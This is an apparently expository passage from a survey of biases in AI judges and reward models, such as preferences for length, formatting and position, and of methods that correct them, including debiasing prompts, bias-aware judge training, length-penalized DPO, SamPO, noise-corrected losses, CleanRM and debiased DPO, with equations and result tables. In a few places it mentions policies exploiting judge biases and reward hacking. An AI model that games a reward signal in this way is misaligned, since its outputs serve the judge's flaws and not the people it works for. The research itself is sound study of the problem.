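Adding a warning about a bias to the judge's prompt is easy, but it can make a small model's judgments worse. Wang, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Making Bias Non-Predictive*, had Qwen3 models choose between a correct and an incorrect answer to exam questions. Some prompts contained a misleading cue, such as a claim that 90% of people chose one option. With a debiasing prompt, the 4-billion-parameter model's accuracy on questions without any cue fell from 66.2% to 40.9%. Random choices would give 50%, so the prompt probably also led to some unusable replies. On questions from other subjects, accuracy fell only from 77.0% to 75.4%.

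Large judges handle longer instructions better, though the effect on bias varies. In Soumik's tests, asking for step-by-step reasoning reduced the preference for markdown from +0.68 to +0.49 for Claude Sonnet 4 and from +0.76 to +0.60 for Gemini 2.5 Pro. Combining the reasoning with a rubric and judging in both orders raised Claude's agreement with people on MT-Bench from 58.0% to 69.5%, but its preference for markdown rose slightly, from +0.68 to +0.73. None of the nine strategies Soumik tried reduced verbosity bias in every judge.

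### Training the judge on biased examples

Wang and colleagues got better results from training than from prompting. They rewarded the model for correct answers on questions where the claimed majority was right half the time, so following it gave no advantage. When the claimed majority was wrong, the 4-billion-parameter model's accuracy rose from 70.1% to 83.3%. Its accuracy without any cue also rose, from 77.0% to 84.4%.

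The training data needed an even split between cues that pointed to the right answer and cues that pointed to the wrong one. When every cue pointed to the wrong answer, the model learned to go against the majority. It kept its original choice more often when the majority was wrong (84.2% of the time, up from 63.6%) but less often when the majority was right (71.2%, down from 90.4%). Counterfactual pairs in which the padded answer always loses could similarly train a model to reject longer answers even when they are better.

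Zhou and colleagues, who built JudgeBiasBench, trained judges to resist many biases at once. For each training pair, GPT-4o wrote additional rejected answers that had subtle errors and a conspicuous feature that can bias judges, such as unwarranted confidence or elaborate formatting. GPT-4o then checked whether the preferred answer was still better, and this check removed 11.9% of the examples. The researchers used reinforcement learning to train judges that write out their verdicts, and they trained reward models with a loss that compares the preferred answer with all of the rejected ones together.

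The table compares ordinary training with this bias-aware training. The bias sensitivity rate is the share of correct verdicts that became wrong when the researchers added a bias. JudgeBench is a separate test of general accuracy.

| Judge | Bias sensitivity rate | JudgeBench accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Reward model, Llama-3.1-8B | 31.2% → 9.3% | 60.6% → 56.6% |
| Reward model, Qwen2.5-7B | 33.3% → 12.2% | 60.9% → 58.3% |
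| Judge that writes verdicts, Qwen2.5-7B | 20.7% → 10.8% | 53.4% → 49.7% |

The judge in the last row had a rate of 26.9% before any training, so ordinary training accounts for some of its total improvement. Accuracy on RewardBench changed by less than one point in all three cases.

A reward model can train on the biased examples without losing accuracy on JudgeBench. When the researchers kept the ordinary loss function for the Qwen reward model and added only the examples, its bias sensitivity still fell to 14.4%, and its JudgeBench accuracy rose to 63.1%. Too many biased examples did harm the judge that writes verdicts, however. When the ratio of biased to ordinary pairs rose from 1:4 to 1:1, its score fell from 79.7% to 75.2% on RewardBench and from 60.7% to 53.2% on RMB, another general test.

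These judges may also have overcorrected. After training, the Llama reward model was right on 77.2% of the original pairs but on 83.7% of the pairs in which the worse answer had gained a biased feature. Ignoring those features would not explain the gain, but penalizing them would, because in most of the benchmark's biased pairs the feature appears only in the worse answer. The bias sensitivity rate counts only verdicts that turn wrong, so it does not show whether a judge ignores confident language or penalizes it. A policy trained with a judge that penalizes confident language might learn to hedge unnecessarily.

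Zhou and colleagues applied the same training to Qwen2.5 models with 0.5 to 14 billion parameters. The reward models had low bias sensitivity at every size, which is encouraging for developers who need a small judge. Among judges that write verdicts, the larger ones were less biased. General accuracy rose with size for both kinds. Zhou and colleagues did not use the judges to train a policy.

### Biases that a repair misses or strengthens

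All of these methods require someone to identify the bias first. For example, nobody would think to write counterfactual pairs for an odd opening phrase until a policy had started to use it. Resistance to one bias also only partly carries over to others. After learning to ignore claimed majorities, Wang and colleagues' 4-billion-parameter model became better at ignoring irrelevant information too, but its position bias remained, and its accuracy when the correct answer came second fell from 47.7% to 40.9%.

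A repair can also strengthen a bias that it does not target. OffsetBias introduced a set of training pairs in which the rejected answer looks good but contains a serious error, and used them to retrain another group's reward model. Zhang and colleagues tested the model before and after this retraining. Its preference for bold type fell from 95.5% to 77.5%, but its preference for lists rose from 68.5% to 84%. An audit of only the targeted biases would have missed this increase.

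Overcorrection can also affect the trained model. *Style-Debiased DPO* (2026) teaches a model new facts using synthetic preference pairs, in which the preferred answers are short and follow a template while the rejected ones are long. Standard DPO learned this difference in style and shortened the model's answers from 28 words to 15. The version designed to remove the style bias lengthened them instead, to 200 words at its best point and 382 by the end of training. When an answer reached the length limit, the model had typically stated its choice near the beginning and then repeated one sentence.

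## Correcting the training objective

A developer can also leave the labels as they are and change what the policy optimizes. Some of these corrections target a known bias, usually length. Others assume only that some labels are wrong, and a third kind uses a few trusted labels to measure how the judge errs.

### A price on every token

Park and colleagues, who found that DPO doubled the length of a small model's answers, subtract a fixed amount $\alpha$ from the reward for each token. The policy then maximizes

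$$\mathbb{E}\big[r(x,y) - \alpha|y|\big] - \beta\, D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(\pi_\theta \,\|\, \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}\big)$$

where $|y|$ is the number of tokens in the response. The optimal policy keeps its usual form, with the penalized reward in the exponent. Solving for $r$ and putting the result into the Bradley–Terry formula, as in the derivation of DPO, gives *length-regularized DPO*:

$$L = -\,\mathbb{E}\Big[\log \sigma\big(m_\theta + \alpha(|y^{+}| - |y^{-}|)\big)\Big]$$

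The added term is positive when the longer response won, which lowers the loss on that pair and weakens its effect on the policy. When the shorter response won, the term is negative and the pair has a stronger effect. With $\alpha = 0.01$ and a length difference of 100 tokens, a pair starts with a weight of 0.73 if the shorter response won and 0.27 if the longer one did, compared with 0.5 in either case under standard DPO.

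If the judge adds a bonus of $b$ per token, the optimal policy under this loss is proportional to

$$\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)\,\exp\!\Big(\frac{r(x,y) + (b-\alpha)|y|}{\beta}\Big)$$

Setting $\alpha = b$ exactly cancels the bias. A smaller $\alpha$ leaves some of it, and a larger one teaches the policy to be too brief. If a judge picks the longer of two equally good answers 60% of the time when they differ by 100 tokens, $\alpha$ should be about 0.004.

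Park and colleagues used per-token penalties of 0.01 for dialogues and 0.05 for Reddit summaries. The answers stayed much closer in length to the starting model's, though they were still slightly longer. By the earlier approximation, in which preferred responses are about $bs^2$ longer than rejected ones, the human labels imply a bonus of 0.0007 per token for dialogues and 0.014 for summaries. The penalties were about 14 and 3.5 times as large, so they should have made the answers shorter than before training. A few very long responses may distort the approximation, but the result also suggests that something besides the labels was lengthening the answers.

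A larger $\beta$ also keeps answers short, but it limits every other change too. Policies trained with a small $\beta$ and a length penalty wrote answers about as long as those trained with $\beta = 0.5$ and no penalty. GPT-4 gave the penalized policies win rates close to 20% higher on dialogues and 15% higher on summaries. Adding the penalty without changing $\beta$ had no statistically significant effect on the win rate on either task.

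### Comparing equal numbers of tokens

Lu and colleagues correct only the loss's own sensitivity to length, which arises because DPO adds up one term per token. Their method, SamPO, draws equally many tokens from both responses:

$$L_{\mathrm{SamPO}} = -\,\mathbb{E}\Big[\log \sigma\Big(\beta\sum_{t\in S^{+}}\log\rho_t(y^{+}) - \beta\sum_{t\in S^{-}}\log\rho_t(y^{-})\Big)\Big]$$

Here $\rho_t$ is the current policy's probability for token $t$ divided by the reference policy's. $S^{+}$ and $S^{-}$ are random sets of tokens from the preferred and rejected responses, each with as many tokens as the shorter response. In the earlier example, each token contributed 0.02, so the 300-token response totaled 6 and the 100-token response totaled 2. SamPO samples 100 tokens from the longer response, so both totals are 2 and the margin is zero.

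SamPO does not change which response wins. If longer responses win 60% of comparisons between evenly matched responses, 60% of those updates still favor the longer response, so SamPO can slow the growth in length without stopping it.

Lu and colleagues compared several losses on the same UltraFeedback labels. One of them, SimPO, drops the reference policy and uses a response's average log-probability per token as the reward. The table gives average answer lengths in tokens and length-controlled win rates on AlpacaEval.

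| Training | Tülu 2 13B, length | Tülu 2 13B, win rate | Llama-3-8B-Instruct, length | Llama-3-8B-Instruct, win rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before preference training | 262 | 10.0% | 421 | 22.9% |
| DPO | 372 | 15.0% | 422 | 23.2% |
| Length-regularized DPO | 250 | 13.4% | 377 | 27.4% |
| SimPO | 336 | 7.8% | 375 | 31.3% |
| SamPO | 339 | 17.6% | 375 | 32.0% |

The length penalty in length-regularized DPO raised Llama's win rate relative to DPO but lowered Tülu's. It also made Tülu's answers shorter than before training, which suggests that the penalty was too strong for that model. SamPO had the highest win rate for both models, even though Tülu's answers were 36% longer with SamPO than with the penalty. GPT-4 judged the answers and also wrote the training labels.

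SamPO also produced more acceptable answers than DPO in a separate human evaluation of a 72-billion-parameter model. Thirty annotators marked answers as acceptable or incorrect in reading comprehension, logical reasoning and role-play. The average share of acceptable answers was 70.0% before preference training, 72.0% after DPO and 78.2% after SamPO. In role-play, DPO lowered the share from 59.1% to 57.4%, while SamPO raised it to 63.6%.

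Length corrections can also go badly wrong without lowering the win rate. When Lu and colleagues trained Pythia 2.8B on dialogues with SimPO, its replies averaged only 15 tokens. It once answered "Sure!" where the preferred reply in the data promised to send some links. GPT-4 still preferred SimPO's replies to the starting model's 79% of the time. On the same data, length-regularized DPO shortened DPO's replies only from 250 tokens to 246. Park and colleagues had achieved a far larger reduction with the same model, so the effect of length-regularized DPO depends heavily on the settings.

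### Penalties in repeated rounds

In iterative DPO, each round's policy becomes the next round's reference policy, so a judge's bonus accumulates. If the judge and $\beta$ stay the same, the exponents from each round add together. A 60% preference for long answers multiplies their odds by 58 in one round at $\beta = 0.1$, and by about 3,300 in two. A correction therefore has to apply in every round.

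Liu, Zhou and colleagues (2024), in *Iterative Length-Regularized Direct Preference Optimization*, tested a length penalty with a 7-billion-parameter policy and a 34-billion-parameter reward model. The first round used existing responses and no penalty. In each of the next two rounds, the latest policy wrote two answers to each prompt, the reward model ranked them, and the loss included a penalty of $\alpha = 0.02$ per token.

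After three rounds of DPO without a length penalty, answers averaged about 5,600 characters, nearly three times the length of GPT-4's. With the penalty, they averaged 2,045. The penalty lowered the ordinary win rate against GPT-4 Preview from 57.6% to 50.3% but raised the length-controlled rate from 45.5% to 50.5%. On Arena-Hard, the policy scored 20.7 with the penalty and 18.1 without it, but a single round of DPO scored 22.1, so the additional rounds did not help on every test.

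The length penalty may have reduced accuracy in mathematics. Accuracy on grade-school problems rose from 72.0% to 73.7% in the first round, then fell to 65.8% after the two penalized rounds. Shorter working could explain the fall, but Liu and colleagues do not report accuracy after three rounds without the penalty. They started the penalty in the second round because leading models on AlpacaEval wrote about 2,000 characters per answer. That target is reasonable for the benchmark but is unrelated to how long the answer to a particular question needs to be.

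### Rewards with a separate part for length

A reward model can learn the length bias in a part that the developer later removes. ODIN, a reward model from 2024 that Lu and colleagues list among earlier length corrections, has two outputs, or heads, on one network. The quality head gives a score $r_q$ and the length head a score $r_\ell$. Leaving out a term that keeps the heads distinct, the training loss is

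$$L = -\,\mathbb{E}\big[\log\sigma(\Delta r_q + \Delta r_\ell)\big] + \lambda\Big(\big|\mathrm{corr}(r_q,|y|)\big| - \mathrm{corr}(r_\ell,|y|)\Big)$$

where $\Delta$ is the preferred response's score minus the rejected one's, $\mathrm{corr}$ is the correlation across responses, and $\lambda$ sets the strength of the second term. The sum of the two heads has to fit the labels. Meanwhile, the second term pushes the quality head's correlation with length toward zero and the length head's correlation toward one. Reinforcement learning then uses only the quality head.

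Correlation with length cannot distinguish a judge's bias from a real advantage of longer answers. Suppose long answers are better by 0.3 on average, and the judge adds a bonus of 0.405. The length head can learn the whole 0.705 difference, so that the quality head scores long and short answers equally on average even though the long ones are better.

Zhang and colleagues, who planted preferences for bold type and lists, also explored a two-head reward for formats. Correlations are harder to estimate for formats than for length, because every response has a length but a batch of training examples may contain very few emojis or links.

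Both designs require the developer to name the bias in advance. Duan, Rong and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Reward Hacking in RLHF via Bayesian Non-negative Reward Modeling*, argue that corrections aimed at one bias generalize poorly. Their reward model instead splits each score into many factors:

$$r(x,y) = \sum_k \theta_k(x,y)\,\Phi_k, \qquad \theta_k,\Phi_k \ge 0$$

$\theta_k$ measures how strongly a response shows factor $k$, and $\Phi_k$ is that factor's value across all responses. The training loss is the average of $-\log\sigma(r^{+}-r^{-})$ plus a penalty for departing from a prior distribution that favors values near zero. Here $r^{+}$ and $r^{-}$ are the rewards of the preferred and rejected responses. The penalty makes the model predict preferences from few factors, which is meant to discourage shortcuts such as length and style.

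Duan and colleagues report less overoptimization and better results on unfamiliar data. However, keeping only a few factors does not ensure that they are the right ones. If a judge consistently favors long answers, length helps predict its labels, so the model may keep length as a factor.

### One flip rate for every label

Some losses correct for random errors without naming any property of the response. *Label smoothing* treats each label as wrong with a fixed probability $\varepsilon$:

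$$L_{\mathrm{smooth}} = -\,\mathbb{E}\big[(1-\varepsilon)\log\sigma(m_\theta) + \varepsilon\log\sigma(-m_\theta)\big]$$

Label smoothing takes most of the loss from the given label and a small part from its opposite. On a pair that appears only once, standard DPO keeps increasing the margin without limit, while smoothing with $\varepsilon = 0.2$ stops the increase at 1.39. Smoothing makes the policy less confident in any single label but does not undo the errors. In the earlier example, flipping 20% of labels reduced a 90% preference to 74%, and smoothing reduces it further, to 64%.

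Noise-corrected DPO, the method behind the error bound that Ray Chowdhury and colleagues proved, subtracts the loss for the opposite label instead of adding it:

$$L_{\mathrm{corr}} = \frac{1}{1-2\varepsilon}\,\mathbb{E}\big[-(1-\varepsilon)\log\sigma(m_\theta) + \varepsilon\log\sigma(-m_\theta)\big]$$

To see why this works, write $\ell(m) = -\log\sigma(m)$ and average the corrected loss over the possible flips. The given label is right with probability $1-\varepsilon$ and wrong with probability $\varepsilon$. The terms in $\ell(-m)$ cancel, and the terms in $\ell(m)$ add up to

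$$\frac{(1-\varepsilon)^2 - \varepsilon^2}{1-2\varepsilon}\,\ell(m) = \ell(m)$$

which is the loss that clean labels would have given. The 74% becomes 90% again.

The correction makes training less stable. At $\varepsilon = 0.2$, the given label has a weight of 1.33 and its opposite a weight of −0.33. At $\varepsilon = 0.4$, the weights are 3 and −2, so chance variation in the data has a much larger effect. On a pair that appears once, the gradient toward a larger margin never fades to zero, so the policy can overfit a wrong label more easily than under standard DPO.

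Neither loss removes a preference for longer answers. The table compares random flips with a judge that picks the longer of two equally good answers 60% of the time. Both corrections use $\varepsilon = 0.2$.

| Share of wins | In the labels | After smoothing | After noise correction | Correct value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Better answer, when 20% of labels flip at random | 74% | 64% | 90% | 90% |
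| Longer of two equally good answers | 60% | 56% | 67% | 50% |

Noise correction turns a share $\tilde P$ into $(\tilde P-\varepsilon)/(1-2\varepsilon)$, which moves every share away from 50%. It assumes that random errors have weakened a real preference, so it strengthens whatever preference is in the labels, including the judge's bias. At $\beta = 0.1$, the 60% preference for long answers multiplies the odds of a long answer by 58, and the corrected 67% multiplies them by 1,024. Smoothing lowers the factor to 11, but it shrinks the reward for quality by a larger proportion than the reward for length. No flip rate turns 60% into 50% without also erasing every real preference.

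### Flip rates that depend on the response

A correction can remove the length bias if it uses a separate flip rate for each kind of error. Suppose the longer answer is better in half of all pairs, and the judge labels all of those pairs correctly but wrongly picks the longer answer in 20% of pairs in which the shorter answer is better. The judge then picks the longer answer in 60% of all pairs. Correcting only for this error gives $(0.6-0.2)/(1-0.2) = 0.5$, the true share of pairs in which the longer answer is better.

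Pan, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *CleanRM*, build this idea into a reward model that learns from "good" or "bad" labels on single responses. Let $\mu(x)$ be the chance that a good response gets a bad label and $\nu(x)$ the chance that a bad response gets a good one, where $x$ now stands for the prompt and response together. If $\ell_1$ and $\ell_0$ are the ordinary losses for the labels "good" and "bad", the corrected losses are

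$$\tilde\ell_1 = \frac{(1-\nu)\,\ell_1 - \mu\,\ell_0}{1-\mu-\nu}, \qquad \tilde\ell_0 = \frac{(1-\mu)\,\ell_0 - \nu\,\ell_1}{1-\mu-\nu}$$

Each formula subtracts part of the loss for the opposite label, in proportion to how likely that response was to receive a wrong label. The denominator is the index $J$ for that response. If both rates equal $\varepsilon$ for every response, the formulas reduce to the noise correction above.

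Noisy labels alone are generally not enough to estimate these rates, so CleanRM also uses a small set of clean labels. One network predicts $\mu$ and $\nu$ for each response and uses them to estimate the response's true label. These estimates are then compared with the clean labels on responses of similar meaning, using optimal transport, which matches two sets of points so that the total difference between matched points is smallest. The network adjusts its predicted rates until the estimates closely match the clean labels, and a second network then learns the reward from the corrected losses.

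*Optimal Transport for LLM Reward Modeling from Noisy Preference* (Pan, Yang and colleagues, 2026) had earlier introduced SelectiveRM, a method that needs no clean labels. It leaves out responses whose labels conflict with those of similar responses. This can catch isolated mistakes. But if a judge overrates all long answers, it gives similar responses consistent labels, and the method could keep the biased labels and drop the correct ones.

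The table compares these methods by $R^2$ on three datasets with simulated errors. $R^2$ is 1 for perfect predictions, 0 for predictions as accurate as always guessing the average label, and negative for worse ones.

| Correction | HelpSteer | UltraFeedback | PKU-SafeRLHF |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | −0.187 | 0.383 | 0.652 |
| One flip rate for all responses, with clean labels | 0.100 | 0.423 | 0.689 |
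| SelectiveRM, without clean labels | 0.286 | 0.458 | 0.769 |
| CleanRM, with clean labels | 0.343 | 0.483 | 0.803 |

Using a single flip rate helped, but on HelpSteer it gave an $R^2$ less than a third of CleanRM's. Policies trained with the better reward models were also safer. After GRPO, Qwen3-8B's safety score on HarmBench, a collection of harmful requests, was 0.665 with the uncorrected reward model, 0.727 with SelectiveRM and 0.794 with CleanRM. For an 8-billion-parameter Llama model, the corresponding scores were 0.522, 0.648 and 0.696.

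These experiments favor CleanRM because the researchers made each label's chance of flipping depend on another reward model's score for the response, which is a smooth pattern for a network to learn. They did not test a judge with a real preference for length or format. CleanRM also reserved 5% of the original training labels as clean, and it does not yet handle labels that compare two responses.

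### Subtracting the judge's measured error

Xia and colleagues avoid estimating flip rates. Their debiased DPO, which they published in February 2026 and revised in December, estimates only how much the judge's errors change the average loss. It starts with $N$ pairs that the AI judge has labeled and $n$ pairs, usually far fewer, that have a human label. The judge labels the human pairs too. The loss is

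$$L_{\mathrm{DB}} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i\,\in\,\mathrm{AI}} \ell_i(\hat z_i) \;-\; \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i\,\in\,\mathrm{human}} w_i\big[\ell_i(\hat z_i) - \ell_i(z_i)\big]$$

where $\ell_i$ is the DPO loss on pair $i$, $\hat z_i$ is the judge's label, $z_i$ is the human label and $w_i$ is a weight. The first sum is ordinary DPO on AI labels. The second estimates how much that loss differs from the one human labels would give, and the formula subtracts the difference.

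The bracket is zero when the two labels agree. When they disagree, it equals the policy's margin $m$ in favor of the human's choice, because $\ell(-m)-\ell(m) = m$. Each disagreement therefore adds a constant push toward the response the human chose.

Consider 1,000 pairs of equally good answers in which the judge picks the longer one 600 times. Let $m$ be the policy's margin in favor of long answers. Ordinary DPO minimizes

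$$0.6\,\ell(m) + 0.4\,\ell(-m)$$

which is lowest when $\sigma(m) = 0.6$, or $m = 0.405$. On another 100 pairs of the same kind, the judge picks the longer answer 60 times and people pick it 50 times. With weights of 1, the estimated error is $0.1\,[\ell(m)-\ell(-m)] = -0.1m$. Subtracting it gives

$$0.6\,\ell(m) + 0.4\,\ell(-m) + 0.1m = 0.5\,\ell(m) + 0.5\,\ell(-m)$$

which is lowest at $m = 0$. At $\beta = 0.1$, the optimal policy's share of long answers falls from 98% to the original 50%. Simply mixing in the human labels would have left most of the bias in place.

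A small human sample makes the estimated error uncertain, and a low $\beta$ magnifies the uncertainty. If the judge and the people disagree on 30 of the 100 pairs, the estimate has a standard error of about 0.054. If the estimate is one standard error too low, long answers still get 55% of the wins, and the optimal policy writes them 90% of the time. With 1,000 human pairs, an estimate one standard error too low would lead the policy to write long answers 66% of the time.

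Xia and colleagues prove a bound on how far the debiased policy falls short of the optimum. In this bound, the number of human labels needed to keep their sampling error below a given level grows in proportion to how often the judge and people disagree. A judge that disagrees with people on 40% of pairs therefore needs four times as many human labels as one that disagrees on 10%. Small judges' labels are cheap but often wrong, so correcting them can take many human labels.

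The weights are needed because human-labeled responses often come from different models than AI-labeled ones. Suppose the judge is biased only on pairs whose responses differ greatly in length, and these make up half of the AI-labeled pairs but a quarter of the human-labeled pairs. Without weights, the average error estimated from the human-labeled pairs would be half the judge's average error on the AI-labeled pairs. Giving the human-labeled pairs with large length differences a weight of 2 corrects this. In general, the weight is the probability that the source of the AI-labeled pairs would write both responses, divided by the probability that the source of the human-labeled pairs would. Xia and colleagues estimate it with a classifier that distinguishes the two sources.

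### What debiased DPO recovered

Xia and colleagues tested the method with three planted biases. For movie-review completions, the judge picked the response that came first when the two had similar sentiment scores. For summaries, it picked the longer one when the lengths differed by more than 4.5 words. For dialogues, it picked the response to which the judge model itself assigned a clearly higher probability. In the summary and dialogue tasks, the judge was based on a 1.7-billion-parameter model and the policy had 1.5 billion parameters. The three judges agreed with the trusted labels on 63–67% of pairs.

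The trusted labels covered 20% of the data. They came from a gold reward model for the reviews, and from Claude Haiku 5.5, used in place of human labelers, for the summaries and dialogues. The table shows win rates against the starting model for reviews and against reference responses for the other two tasks.

| Task and evaluator | DPO on mixed labels | Debiased DPO | DPO on trusted labels only |
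|---|---|---|---|
| Reviews, gold reward model | 83.1% | 86.8% | 89.9% |
| Summaries, Claude Haiku 5.5 | 71.8% | 74.6% | 81.6% |
| Summaries, GPT-6 Luna | 71.9% | 74.1% | 77.2% |
| Dialogues, Claude Haiku 5.5 | 57.0% | 59.7% | 64.5% |
| Dialogues, GPT-6 Luna | 53.8% | 55.4% | 58.9% |

Debiased DPO closed 55% of the gap for reviews and 29–41% for the other tasks. The result for GPT-6 Luna is useful because that model supplied no labels. But each method had only one training run, and some of the gains, especially for dialogues, are small enough to be due to chance. Reweighting raised the summary win rates by only about half a point, which is within the margin of error. The researchers limited the weights to between 0.8 and 1.25 to keep a few pairs from dominating, so a pair that needed a weight of 2 would have received only 1.25.

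Increasing the share of trusted labels generally helped. As it rose from 5% to 30% of the summary data, the win rate with Claude Haiku 5.5 as judge rose from 69.5% to 76.3%. With GPT-6 Luna as judge, the method had almost no advantage over mixed-label DPO at the 5% share, with a win rate of 69.9% against 69.5%.

The review task comes close to the missing test of how position bias affects a policy. The two completions in each AI-labeled pair were independent samples from the same model, so their order carried no information and the bias should have acted like random label flips. The experiment had no fixed-order condition in which the policy could have learned a style from the bias. The summary results also only partly test transmission, because they are win rates and do not show whether the planted preference for length disappeared from the policy's writing.

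Debiased DPO can only move a policy toward the preferences of whoever supplies the trusted labels. Xia and colleagues also tested a version for online training, which estimates how often people would prefer the policy's answers to the reference policy's and subtracts the judge's measured error from that estimate. On summaries, this version raised the win rate under Claude Haiku 5.5 from 65.6% to 69.8%, but the win rate under GPT-6 Luna fell slightly, from 67.7% to 67.0%. If the trusted evaluator overrates long answers as the judge does, the correction will not remove that bias.

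### Repairing the labels or the loss

A developer can repair the labels once and use them for every later reward model or policy, but a changed loss has to suit each training run. The same type of length penalty made Tülu's answers too short but improved Llama's, and finding the right $\alpha$ can mean training several policies.

Chen and colleagues therefore moved the length penalty into the data, subtracting it from Zephyr's implicit reward before choosing each preference pair. They could search for the best penalty per character, $\alpha$, without any additional policy training. With $\alpha$ at 0.023, the winning responses went from being 1,031 characters longer than the losing ones on average to 21 characters shorter.

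Changing the loss can address problems that remain after the labels are balanced. In DPO, the number of tokens in the responses affects individual updates even when long and short responses win equally often. SamPO removes this dependence and keeps pairs that a length filter would discard. In iterative training, a penalty in the loss applies automatically to new answers, while a label correction has to be repeated for each new set of pairs.

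The main weakness of a length penalty is that it penalizes useful detail as much as padding. Suppose a question needs a long answer, and the answer with 200 more tokens has a true reward 1.5 higher. Even with accurate labels, a penalty of $\alpha = 0.01$ per token subtracts 2 from that difference, so the short answer scores 0.5 higher. At $\beta = 0.1$, the optimal policy then multiplies the short answer's odds against the long one by about 148. Counterfactual pairs can teach a reward model to distinguish padding from detail, though they can also overcorrect. Debiased DPO does not systematically favor short answers, because the direction of its correction depends on what people chose.

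Zhang and colleagues come closest to examining both approaches together, since they tried deleting formatted responses from the data and explored the two-head reward. Lu and colleagues compared different losses on the same labels, while Chen and colleagues corrected the labels and kept the standard loss. These studies used different policies, judges and numbers of rounds, so their results do not show which approach works better.

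Xia and colleagues also don't compare debiased DPO with an obvious alternative. A developer with trusted labels for 20% of the data could use them to retrain the small judge, then have it relabel the rest, much as Tao and Li trained their 125-million-parameter judge on human labels. Comparing a policy trained on the resulting data with one trained by debiased DPO would show whether the trusted labels help more when used to retrain the judge or to correct the loss.

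To test length corrections fairly, researchers would train the same starting model on the same pairs in four ways: with no correction, with corrected labels, with a corrected loss, and with both. They would include questions that call for long answers as well as short ones, and have people judge the results. Using both corrections can overcorrect. If the original labels favor long answers 60% of the time and the repaired labels favor neither length, a penalty chosen for the original labels would create a 60% preference for short answers.
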